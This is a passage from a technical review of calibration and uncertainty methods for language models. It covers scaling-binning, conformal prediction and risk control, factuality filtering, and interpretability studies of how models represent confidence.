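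Very narrow bins inflate the measured error instead, so Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the error expected from chance. It needs examples in proportion to the square root of the number of bins, while the standard estimator needs them in proportion to the number of bins.

They also propose the scaling-binning calibrator, a correction whose error can be measured. It splits the calibration set into three parts. It fits a smooth function to the first part, as in Platt scaling, and uses the second to set bin boundaries so that each bin holds equally many answers. It then averages the fitted values for the third part within each bin, and this average becomes the confidence for every answer that falls there. Fitted values within a bin lie close together, so their average is less noisy than that of the outcomes used in histogram binning, which are all 0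 or 1. This reduces the number of examples needed from *B*/ε² to roughly 1/ε² + *B*. With 100 bins, calibration error was 35% lower than with histogram binning on the CIFAR-10 image data and five times lower on ImageNet.

The method produces a limited set of confidence values, with ties inside each bin. It also depends on suitable calibration data. When Xie and colleagues fitted it to general instructions, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's ECE on MMLU barely changed, from 0.298 to 0.296, and Qwen-7B's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.272 to 0.320.

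The ECE figures for ATS and Thermometer come from binned estimates of continuous scores, so the errors that remain after correction may be larger than reported. The improvements are probably real, because the Brier score, which uses no bins, also fell. On MMLU, Thermometer lowered the score from 0.191 to 0.162, and ATS lowered it from 0.313 to 0.227 for the smaller Llama 2 model.

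## Prediction sets with a guaranteed error rate

Temperature scaling and its relatives can make confidence more accurate, but they don't guarantee a limit on the remaining error on new questions. Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees a limit on how often the set will miss the right one. The engineer chooses this limit in advance. If she chooses 10%, the sets will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, however bad the model is. The share of cases in which the set contains the right answer is called coverage.

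Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Craig Saunders published an early version of conformal prediction in 1999. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. The main one is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases together with the new case would not change their joint distribution. A random sample of questions meets this condition if the new question comes from the same source.

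### The algorithm and its proof

Split conformal prediction is the most widely used version. As Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, it has four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score *s*(*x*, *y*), a number that is high when answer *y* fits question *x* badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to *y*.
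2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the *n* examples in the calibration set.
3. Sort these scores and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where α is the chosen error rate and the brackets mean rounding up: $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold:

$$C(x)=\{y: s(x,y)\le \hat q\}$$

With 99 calibration examples and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new multiple-choice question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

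| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 | A |
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 | A, B |
| 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.20 | A, B, C, D |

The proof is short. Consider the score of the correct answer to the new question, which the engineer doesn't know. Together with the 99 calibration scores, it makes 100 scores. If there are no ties, exchangeability means that the new score is equally likely to be the lowest, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. The set contains the correct answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens when the new score is among the lowest 90 of the 100, which has a probability of 90/100. In general:

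$$1-\alpha\ \le\ \Pr\bigl(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\bigr)=\frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1}\ <\ 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Ties can only raise the coverage. Nothing in the argument depends on whether the model is accurate or its probabilities are calibrated.

The calibration set can be too small for the chosen error rate. With 8 examples and a 10% error rate, *k* is 9, but there is no ninth score. The threshold is then infinite, and the prediction set contains every possible answer. A 90% guarantee needs at least 9 examples, a 99% guarantee at least 99, and a 99.9% guarantee at least 999.

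The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. If the examples are independent and their scores have no ties, coverage varies between calibration sets of 99 examples with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A hospital that calibrates only once could therefore have 87% coverage from then on. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

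### Coverage is not confidence in an answer

The 90% in a 90% prediction set is an average over questions, not the probability that a particular answer is right. Suppose a method produces sets for 100 four-option questions. Forty sets have one option, and 34 of them are right. Another 40 have two or three options, and 36 of them contain the right answer. The last 20 list all four options, so they always contain the right answer. Coverage is therefore 34 + 36 + 20 = 90 out of 100. But a reader who sees a single option should be only 85% confident in it, and the guarantee doesn't help a reader who sees the set {A, B} choose between A and B.

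The guarantee also holds if the scores are random noise. On four-option questions, each option would then have a 90% chance of being in the set, and the average set would contain 3.6 options. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the usefulness of the sets depends mainly on the score.

The nonconformity score affects the prediction sets only through how it orders answers. Applying the same strictly increasing function to every score, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope, changes the threshold in the same way, so every set stays the same. Better discrimination makes the sets smaller, but better calibration alone does not necessarily do so.

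### Average coverage and group coverage

Suppose a method's prediction sets have 95% coverage on the easy nine-tenths of questions and 45% on the hard tenth. Average coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, so the method meets a 90% guarantee, but its sets miss the right answer on 55% of hard questions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions could be accurate for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

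Each patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like them, which is called conditional coverage:

$$\Pr\bigl(Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\mid X_{n+1}=x\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\text{for almost every } x$$

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can achieve this without further assumptions about the data. For numerical predictions, such a method would give intervals of infinite average length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring. A finite sample contains no other case with exactly the same *x*, so it can't rule out that outcomes at that point are completely different from those nearby. Text prompts can recur, but almost every long one is new, so the practical difficulty is similar.

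Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement: coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to run ordinary conformal prediction with an error rate of αδ. To get 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of patients, the engineer aims for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in a single tenth of the patients, the error rate there is 0.5% ÷ 10% = 5%. This method usually makes the intervals far too wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

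This demand makes the prediction sets so large because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common. If the engineer names the groups in advance, she can compute a separate threshold for each. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every large enough group that contains the patient and use the highest. They show that this works well if the collection of groups is simple relative to the number of calibration examples.

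Guaranteeing coverage for each group requires many labeled examples. Dividing 99 examples equally among ten groups leaves about ten in each. For a 90% guarantee, the threshold is then the highest score in the group, and coverage has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Groups that nobody defined get no guarantee of their own. Another remedy is to make stronger assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a method by Zhang and Candès that achieves approximate conditional coverage if the scores follow a mixture distribution.

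A better score can also narrow the gap between groups, though without a guarantee. The simple score, 1 minus the answer's probability, tends to cover easy groups too often and hard ones too rarely. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) use a different score. They list the answers from most to least likely and add up the probabilities until they reach *y*:

$$s(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{r(y)}p_{(j)}$$

Here $p_{(j)}$ is the *j*-th largest probability and *r*(*y*) is the position of *y* in the list. When the model spreads its probability over many answers, more of them fit under the threshold, so hard questions get larger sets.

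### What temperature scaling does to the sets

Engineers often apply temperature scaling before conformal prediction, assuming that better probabilities will give better sets. Two research groups found in 2024 that temperature scaling usually makes adaptive sets larger. The table shows results for image classifiers with a 90% coverage target, from Dabah and Tirer's *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024). Each cell shows the value before and after temperature scaling. The last column averages the gap between actual coverage and 90%, in percentage points, over the 5% of classes where that gap is largest.

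| Data and network | Fitted temperature | Average set size, simple score | Average set size, APS | Class coverage gap, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 5.0 → 2.4 |

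Overall coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 90%, consistent with the proof. Temperature scaling hardly affected sets based on the simple score. On CIFAR-10, their average size is below 1 because the classifier is 95% accurate and can reach 90% coverage with at most one answer per image, leaving some sets empty. With scaling, the adaptive sets grew by more than half on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but their coverage became more even across classes.

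A small example shows why the adaptive sets grow. Suppose the threshold comes from a hard calibration question whose answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the third answer is correct. Its APS score is the sum of the first three probabilities, so the threshold is 0.90. A typical new question has probabilities of 0.88, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02. Only the first answer fits under the threshold, because adding the second brings the sum to 0.95.

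At a temperature of 2, the threshold falls to 0.84. The top probability on the typical question falls much further, from 0.88 to 0.62, and adding the second answer brings the total to only 0.79, so the set grows to two answers. Temperature scaling flattens confident predictions more than ones that were already fairly flat, such as those on the hard questions that usually set the threshold.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found the same pattern with six calibration methods, including Platt and vector scaling. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.088 to 0.036 and raised the average size of adaptive sets from 4.9 to 6.7. The other methods also lowered ECE and enlarged the sets. Lowering the temperature shrank the sets. For one ImageNet classifier, the average size fell from 20 answers at a temperature of 1.3 to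 5 at 0.5. Below about 0.2, rounding errors made the sets grow again.

Xi and colleagues treat the larger sets as a loss and propose choosing the temperature by how close the scores of the correct answers are to the threshold, while Dabah and Tirer see a trade-off between small sets and even coverage. Dabah and Tirer recommend using one temperature for the confidence that users see and another for constructing the sets, which is sensible because the two outputs don't need to share a temperature. However, these measurements come from classifiers with 10 to 1,000 classes, and sets for a four-option question can grow much less.

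### Sets of sampled texts

The basic algorithm checks every possible answer, which is impossible when the answer is free text. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the set by sampling instead. The model generates responses one at a time, and the method discards any response that has too low a probability or closely resembles one already in the set. Sampling stops when the estimated chance that the set contains an acceptable response is high enough, or after 20 samples.

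If each sample had an independent 30% chance of being right, the probability that at least one of seven was right would be 1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.92. But nobody knows that chance for a new question, and a model that makes a mistake once is likely to repeat it. The method therefore has to use a calibration set to determine when to stop sampling. It must set three thresholds, for probability, similarity and stopping, so it can no longer choose them by sorting a single list of scores.

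Quach and colleagues use a procedure called Learn Then Test. It treats each combination of thresholds as a hypothesis to test: that its miss rate on new questions is above the target ε. If a combination misses on *m* of the *n* calibration questions, the p-value is the probability of seeing so few misses when the true rate is ε:

$$p=\Pr\bigl(\text{Binomial}(n,\varepsilon)\le m\bigr)$$

With 100 calibration questions and a target of 10%, four misses give a p-value of 0.024 and five give 0.058, so at the usual 5% level a combination passes only if it misses at most four times. Testing many combinations increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so the procedure must correct for this. With ten combinations, the simplest correction, dividing the 5% by the number of tests, would allow only two misses. To make the correction less strict, Quach and colleagues use part of the data to find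 promising combinations and test them in a fixed order on the rest. From those that pass, they choose one that gives small sets and draws few unnecessary samples.

The method guarantees that, with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of calibration set, the miss rate is at most ε. This protects an engineer who calibrates only once, because the basic algorithm limits the miss rate only on average over calibration sets. If no combination passes, the method returns no set.

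Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and TriviaQA questions, with 100 random splits of the data for each. The average miss rate never exceeded the target. On TriviaQA, stopping rules that used the model's probabilities gave sets less than half as large as those from drawing a fixed number of samples. On the reports and summaries, the two approaches gave sets of similar size. The models were small by current standards. The X-ray reports came from a version of GPT-2, and the TriviaQA answers came from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

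A doctor given five X-ray reports and a guarantee that at least one is probably acceptable still has to work out which one. Quach and colleagues therefore also identify individual sentences that are likely to be correct, with a separate guarantee for those sentences.

### Deleting claims until the rest are reliable

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) returns a single text that is less specific than the model's original answer. GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into separate claims. It then writes five more answers to the same question, and each claim's score is the number of those answers that also contain it. The method deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and joins the rest into a new text.

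To choose the threshold, people mark each claim in the calibration answers as true or false. For each of the *n* calibration answers, the method finds the lowest threshold at which all the remaining claims are true. Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the one scored 2 is false. The threshold must be just above 2, which also removes the true claim scored 1. The method then uses the *k*-th smallest of these thresholds, with the same *k* as before. The earlier proof applies to the thresholds as it did to the scores, so the probability that a new filtered answer contains no false claims is at least 1 − α.

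Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets. The table gives approximate results.

| Task | Answers with no false claims, before | After | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 25–30% | 80% | half |
| Search questions (Natural Questions) | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

Over repeated splits of each dataset in half, average accuracy was very close to the target. But with only 25 calibration answers, the standard deviation of accuracy across splits was about 9 percentage points.

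The share of claims deleted doesn't always show how much usefulness is lost. In one of their mathematics examples, GPT-4 gets one of three powers of *i* wrong, so its sum is wrong too. The filter removes the errors and leaves correct steps but no solution. An empty answer also counts as correct, because it contains no false claims.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tackle two weaknesses of this approach: it protects only the average prompt, and it deletes too much. Instead of a single threshold, they fit a function *g* of the prompt's features, such as its topic. The function minimises the pinball loss:

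$$\ell_\alpha(r)=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,r & \text{if } r\ge 0\\ \alpha\,|r| & \text{if } r<0\end{cases}\qquad\text{where } r=s_i-g(x_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the threshold that answer *i* needs. With α at 0.1, setting the threshold one unit too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and setting it one unit too high adds 0.1. The constant threshold with the lowest total loss is therefore high enough for 90% of the answers. If *g* can take a different value for each group, every group gets its own threshold and 90% guarantee. The fit should also include the new answer, but its $s_i$ is unknown, so the method tries different values for it.

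They tested this on biographies that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They allowed up to three false claims per biography because the available scores separated true claims from false ones so poorly. With Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold, the error rate depended on how often people viewed the person's Wikipedia page. The conditional method met its target error rate at every level of popularity by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

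In their medical test, meeting a strict guarantee meant removing most of the model's claims. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered questions from four collections of health queries, and the target was a 90% chance that an answer contained no unsupported claims. Filtering with Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score kept only 24% of the claims on average, while a learned combination of four scores kept 39%.

Cherian and colleagues then let the error rate vary between answers, instead of fixing it and accepting whatever text remains. Their level-adaptive method aims to keep at least 70% of the claims and reports a probability of correctness for each answer. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%.

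The method uses conformal prediction to produce calibrated confidence. Among answers on a given topic with a reported probability between 70% and 80%, it guarantees that between 70% and 80% are free of unsupported claims. This guarantee holds for each named group and is probably more useful to a reader than a 90% guarantee on a text with most of its content missing.

All these methods edit or select text that the model has already written. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead calibrates a family of output distributions that the system samples from, to avoid the limitations of filtering afterwards.

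### Controlling the errors of a model that can abstain

A prediction set either contains the right answer or misses it. Conformal risk control, by Angelopoulos, Bates and three co-authors, extends the guarantee to other kinds of loss, such as the share of tumour pixels that a scan analysis overlooks. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration case *i*, between 0 and 1, when the system uses a caution setting λ. The loss must never rise as λ increases. The engineer picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

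$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

and the expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, 99 examples and an α of 0.1 allow nine misses, which gives the same threshold as split conformal prediction.

Abstention fits this scheme. The model answers only if its confidence is at least λ, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. With 99 calibration questions and an α of 0.05, the engineer can lower λ as long as the model gives at most four wrong answers on those questions.

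This bounds wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. If the model answers 20 questions out of 100 and gets 5 of them wrong, it meets the 5% target, but 25% of the answers it gives are wrong. Raising the threshold can increase or decrease the error rate among answered questions, so conformal risk control does not apply directly to that rate.

Learn Then Test controls the error rate among the questions a model answers. The engineer starts with a very cautious confidence threshold, counts the errors among the calibration questions that the model answers, and computes a binomial p-value to test whether the error rate is below the target. She lowers the threshold step by step until a test fails, then keeps the last threshold that passed. To show at the 5% level that fewer than 10% of answers are wrong, she needs at least 29 answered questions, even if all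 the answers are correct. How many questions the model can go on to answer depends on its discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. If some of its most confident answers are wrong, even the first threshold may fail, and the system must then abstain on every question.

Similar methods now apply to longer processes. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* cites three such methods from 2025 and 2026 that calibrate when a model should stop reasoning or when a system should reject an agent's attempt at a task.

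### The argument from guarantees

The argument for choosing a conformal method whenever errors would have serious consequences rests on several premises, each open to objection. Mohri and Hashimoto argue that in fields such as health and law, safe use of a language model requires outputs that are correct with a known probability. Conformal methods can provide this for any model, while temperature scaling and changes to a model's activations come with no such guarantee.

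The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Cherian and colleagues acknowledge that users' prompts may change over time. Their method can account for kinds of change that the engineer specifies in advance, but the guarantee does not cover other changes, and the system's output does not show when the guarantee no longer holds.

The argument also assumes that the calibration labels measure what users care about. In Cherian and colleagues' medical test, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. Another language model had written many of those references, and only 201 questions had answers by physicians that the benchmark treats as a gold standard. Quach and colleagues accepted a sentence in an X-ray report if its word overlap with a radiologist's sentence was at least 0.4 out of 1. "There is mild edema" and "There is no edema" overlap by 0.75,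 though they contradict each other. Mohri and Hashimoto checked claims by hand, but counted subjective ones as correct. Expert labelling would address this problem and is affordable for 99 examples, but much less so if each of 50 medical specialties needs its own guarantee.

An average error rate may be enough for a hospital manager planning for thousands of cases, but a patient needs to know how reliable the answer is for people like her. Barber and colleagues showed that no method can guarantee coverage for every possible group without making the prediction sets too large to be useful. The best available alternative is to guarantee it for groups that doctors already consider important, such as age bands or diagnoses.

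A more serious problem is the assumption that removing claims never makes an answer worse. Cherian and colleagues' proof requires that deleting a claim can't increase the loss and that an empty answer has zero loss. This is reasonable if only false statements cause harm. But if a filter keeps the dose of a drug and deletes a true warning about an interaction, the answer becomes more dangerous while still counting as correct. Abstaining can also do harm when a patient needs to act quickly. A loss function that counted these harms would violate the proof's conditions. An engineer could still use Learn Then Test, which doesn't require the loss to decrease as more claims are removed, but would have to assign a loss to every omission in the calibration set.

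A medical answer with only 24% of its claims left may be of little use, even if it meets the guaranteed error rate. If the scores don't separate true claims from false ones, the filter must delete many claims to meet the chosen error rate. The value of a conformal method therefore depends on the quality of the score, which the guarantee does not improve.

Finally, a bound on the error rate comes from fresh labelled cases, which an engineer can use to test any fixed system. The argument is therefore wrong to treat conformal methods as the only source of a bound. If a model with rescaled confidence or altered activations makes at most four errors in 100 independent test cases, a binomial test shows at the 5% level that its error rate is below 10%. Conformal methods add a way to choose a threshold that meets a target error rate, and an engineer can apply them after either kind of correction.

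## What activations reveal about confidence

Most of the methods so far use only a model's numerical outputs. Researchers have also traced how those outputs arise by recording the model's activations, replacing some of them and measuring how the outputs change. This work identifies components that an intervention could target and can show whether the activations contain information about correctness that the confidence score lacks.

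### Neurons that act as a temperature

Some language models develop something close to temperature scaling during pre-training. Each neuron in an MLP computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the residual stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examines neurons in the last layer whose vectors are unusually long but hardly change any logit directly. Training penalises large weights, so these vectors should have shrunk if they had no effect. The neurons therefore had to affect the output in some other way.

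Earlier work named entropy neurons after entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix turns the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen of the 768 independent directions have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. They still affect the output because the final normalisation divides the whole residual stream by a measure of its size, which these neurons change.

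Suppose the residual stream has a length of 100, and entropy neurons add a perpendicular vector of length 75 in an ignored direction. The new length is

$$\sqrt{100^2+75^2}=125$$

The normalisation now divides by a number 1.25 times as large. Leaving aside any constant terms, every logit shrinks to 80% of its former value, the same effect as a temperature of 1.25. If two options had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, they now have 0.85 and 0.15, and the top token stays the same. A perpendicular vector of length 10 would bring the total length to only 100.5 and the temperature to 1.005, which helps explain why these neurons need such long vectors.

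To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the measurement while holding the normalisation's divisor constant. In GPT-2 Small, holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed a large part of the effect for six entropy neurons. The normalisation accounted for about 80% of entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so the temperature analogy fits those two models less well.

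Unlike a temperature that an engineer sets once for all inputs, an entropy neuron's activation varies from token to token. When the same 100 tokens appear twice in a row, GPT-2 Small predicts the second copy with high confidence. Stolfo and colleagues capped one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first copy, and the entropy of the predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%, which shows that the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

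The last layer also contains token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. This moves the model's predicted distribution towards or away from the overall token frequencies in that data. Unlike a change of temperature, it can change which token is most likely.

These experiments measured the entropy of next-token predictions, not the calibration of answers to questions. Entropy also means something different when the next token states the model's confidence. If a model is about to write "95", a higher temperature makes that number less probable relative to other numbers. It doesn't make the model favor lower numbers, and a model that always picks the most likely token still writes "95".

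### How calibration changes from layer to layer

Entropy neurons are in the last layer, but Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, found that confidence changes over several layers before it. They used the logit lens, which takes the residual stream after each layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation and output matrix to get the probabilities of the answers. Applying it to multiple-choice questions gives an accuracy and an ECE for every layer.

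Joshi and colleagues found that in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with layers numbered 0 to 31, accuracy on MMLU stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until about layer 22 and levelled off by layer 26. Calibration error (ECE) kept rising until about layer 28 as the model became overconfident, then fell over the last few layers while accuracy hardly changed. They call this last stage a confidence correction phase and saw similar trends in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

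Part of this pattern may be an artifact of the logit lens. Training fits the output matrix to the last layer's residual stream, so the model never uses the probabilities this matrix yields at layer 28. The pattern is also clearest on factual questions. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rises gradually through the layers, so it is hard to separate a change in confidence from a change in the answer.

Joshi and colleagues averaged the direction in which the residual stream moves over the last three layers. Adding a small multiple of this vector to Phi-2's activations lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. A vector computed from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions. It did not transfer to Mistral or Llama 2.

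They also tested whether the directions that the output matrix nearly ignores matter for calibration. They deleted the weakest 5%, 10% and 15% of the matrix's directions and found only small fluctuations in ECE, upwards in some layers and downwards in others. This result is compatible with Stolfo and colleagues' finding of entropy neurons in the same model, Phi-2, because the test could hardly have detected them. Entropy neurons lengthen the residual stream, which is normalised before it reaches the output matrix. Deleting directions that the matrix already ignores therefore changes neither that length nor the temperature. Phi-2 may use both mechanisms.

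### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

When a model answers a question and then rates its confidence, it might work out the rating only when prompted for it, by going back over the question and answer. Or it might compute something like confidence while producing the answer, store it, and retrieve it later. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence for storage and retrieval.

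The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, followed by instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with "Confidence:". A transformer can attend only to earlier tokens, so its computation at the line break after the answer can't depend on the request for a rating.

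One experiment took the average difference in activations between 25 questions with the highest confidence rating and 25 with the lowest, and added it to the residual stream. Adding it at the line break shifted the rating most in layers 21 to 25, while adding it at the final colon, just before the model writes the rating, shifted it most in layers 30 to 35. Adding it at the token just after the line break had no effect. This order is consistent with confidence forming at the line break and later moving to the colon.

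The vector could have shifted the rating merely by disturbing the model, so Kumaran and colleagues also moved activations between questions. They took the activation at the line break from a question with a low rating and inserted it into the run for a question with a high rating. The rating fell, even though the original question and answer were still in the model's context. Activations from another question with a high rating had much less effect. The activation at the line break therefore contains at least some information about confidence, not just about the particular answer.

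They traced the route by blocking attention between chosen tokens. To minimize other routes, they used a short prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. The table shows how often the number changed.

| Blocked connection | Numbers that changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | about 10%, the same as for an irrelevant token |
| Final colon to line break | up to about 21%, in layers 30 to 36 |
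| Line break to answer | about 20%, in layers 22 to 28 |

The results from Kumaran and colleagues support the claim that the model doesn't compute its confidence at the final colon by looking back at the question and answer. They don't establish the broader conclusion that Kumaran and colleagues draw, that the model doesn't compute its confidence on demand. In the original prompt, more than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the line break and the colon, and some of the computation could happen there. Blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of the ratings in that prompt, compared with 40% when only the line break could still attend to it. The line break is therefore one important store of the information, but much of the information appears to travel by other routes.

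The average log probability of the answer's tokens explained only 8.4% of the variation in the model's confidence ratings, while the activations at the line break explained substantially more. The ratings therefore reflect more than the model's token probabilities. For comparison, ratings from another run, with the instructions placed before the question, explained 40% of the variation.

Kumaran and colleagues describe the model's stated confidence ratings as a "richer" evaluation of the answer, but the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

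### Accuracy and stated confidence point in different directions

If a model's confidence rating contains more information than its token probabilities but distinguishes correct from incorrect answers no better, the extra information may have little to do with correctness. Miao and Ungar, whose steering method came up earlier, trained one probe to predict how often the model answers a question correctly and another to predict its stated confidence, and compared the two directly.

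A probe of this kind is a linear function of the activations. For each question, it multiplies the activation vector *h* by a weight vector *w* and adds a constant:

$$\hat y = w\cdot h+b$$

The accuracy probe learned to predict the share of right answers among 50 samples, using a prompt that asked only for a solution. The confidence probe learned to predict the number the model gave when the prompt asked it to rate its chance of solving the problem, but not to solve it. On new questions, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation (an R² of 0.55) and the confidence probe explained 85%. These figures are for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, but Miao and Ungar report the same pattern in three models.

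The cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. It was below 0.04 in every layer. Two random vectors would have a cosine about as low, because this model's activations have 3,584 dimensions and almost all pairs of directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular.

Values measured along perpendicular directions can still be related. On a chart of height against weight, the axes are perpendicular, but taller people still tend to be heavier. Similarly, the low cosine between the two probes' directions shows that moving the activations along one would hardly change the other probe's reading, but confidence and accuracy could still be related across questions.

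In an appendix, Miao and Ungar address this gap by extracting ten directions for each property instead of one and looking for the combinations of five from each set that correlate most strongly across questions. The correlation never exceeded 0.40 and was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers. The confidence probe kept 96–99% of its R² after they deleted all ten accuracy directions, while the accuracy probe kept 72–96% after they deleted the ten confidence directions. Stated confidence and accuracy are therefore weakly related in this model, though in some layers the directions that predict stated confidence also carry a noticeable share of the information about accuracy.

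Miao and Ungar computed a second pair of directions, one for stated confidence and one for accuracy, by subtracting the average activations for low values from those for high values. The cosine between the two directions depended on the prompt. It rose to 0.26 at layer 21 when the prompt asked only for a rating. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine was negative in every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15, which means that activations typical of high stated confidence lay in the direction typical of low accuracy.

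Miao and Ungar call this the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a sign of confidence. Their set-up doesn't test that explanation. The combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning that could interfere with the rating. At that point, the conditions differ in what the prompt requests. A direct test would ask for the solution first and record the activations as the model works through it.

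### One set of circuits or two

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked the similar-sounding question of whether the parts of a model that recall a fact also determine its uncertainty. The title stands for "shared circuits for interpretable uncertainty representations", where a circuit is a group of components that together perform a task. They studied eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, mostly on fact-recall tasks.

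They had each model answer every question 32 times, trained a probe on the last layer's activations to predict the share of right answers, and used the probe's output as the model's confidence. They then used causal tracing, which runs the model three times. The clean run uses the question as written. The corrupted run replaces the tokens that name the question's subject with zeros, which hides whom or what the question is about. The restored run repeats the corrupted run but puts back the clean activation at one position in one layer. If this recovers much of the right answer's probability, that location matters for recall.

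If recall and uncertainty share circuits, restoring the activations at a location should bring the right answer's probability and the probe's confidence back toward their clean values by the same proportion. For the question "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", almost the same locations mattered for both. An exception was "What is the owner of Google Street View?" Restoring the activations at the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the right answer, which is also "Google".

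Teplica and colleagues also zeroed the outputs of attention and MLP layers, one layer at a time and in random combinations. Accuracy and the probe's output largely responded to the same changes. They conclude that the same parts of the network produce answers and uncertainty, at least when the model recalls facts. The result is partly built into the method, because they trained the probe to predict accuracy. If corrupting the subject prevents the model from retrieving the fact, a good probe should report lower confidence.

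### Whether the findings conflict

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a sophisticated self-evaluation, Miao and Ungar find it almost unrelated to accuracy, and Teplica and colleagues find that uncertainty and answers share circuits. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

| Study | Models | Task for the model | "Confidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
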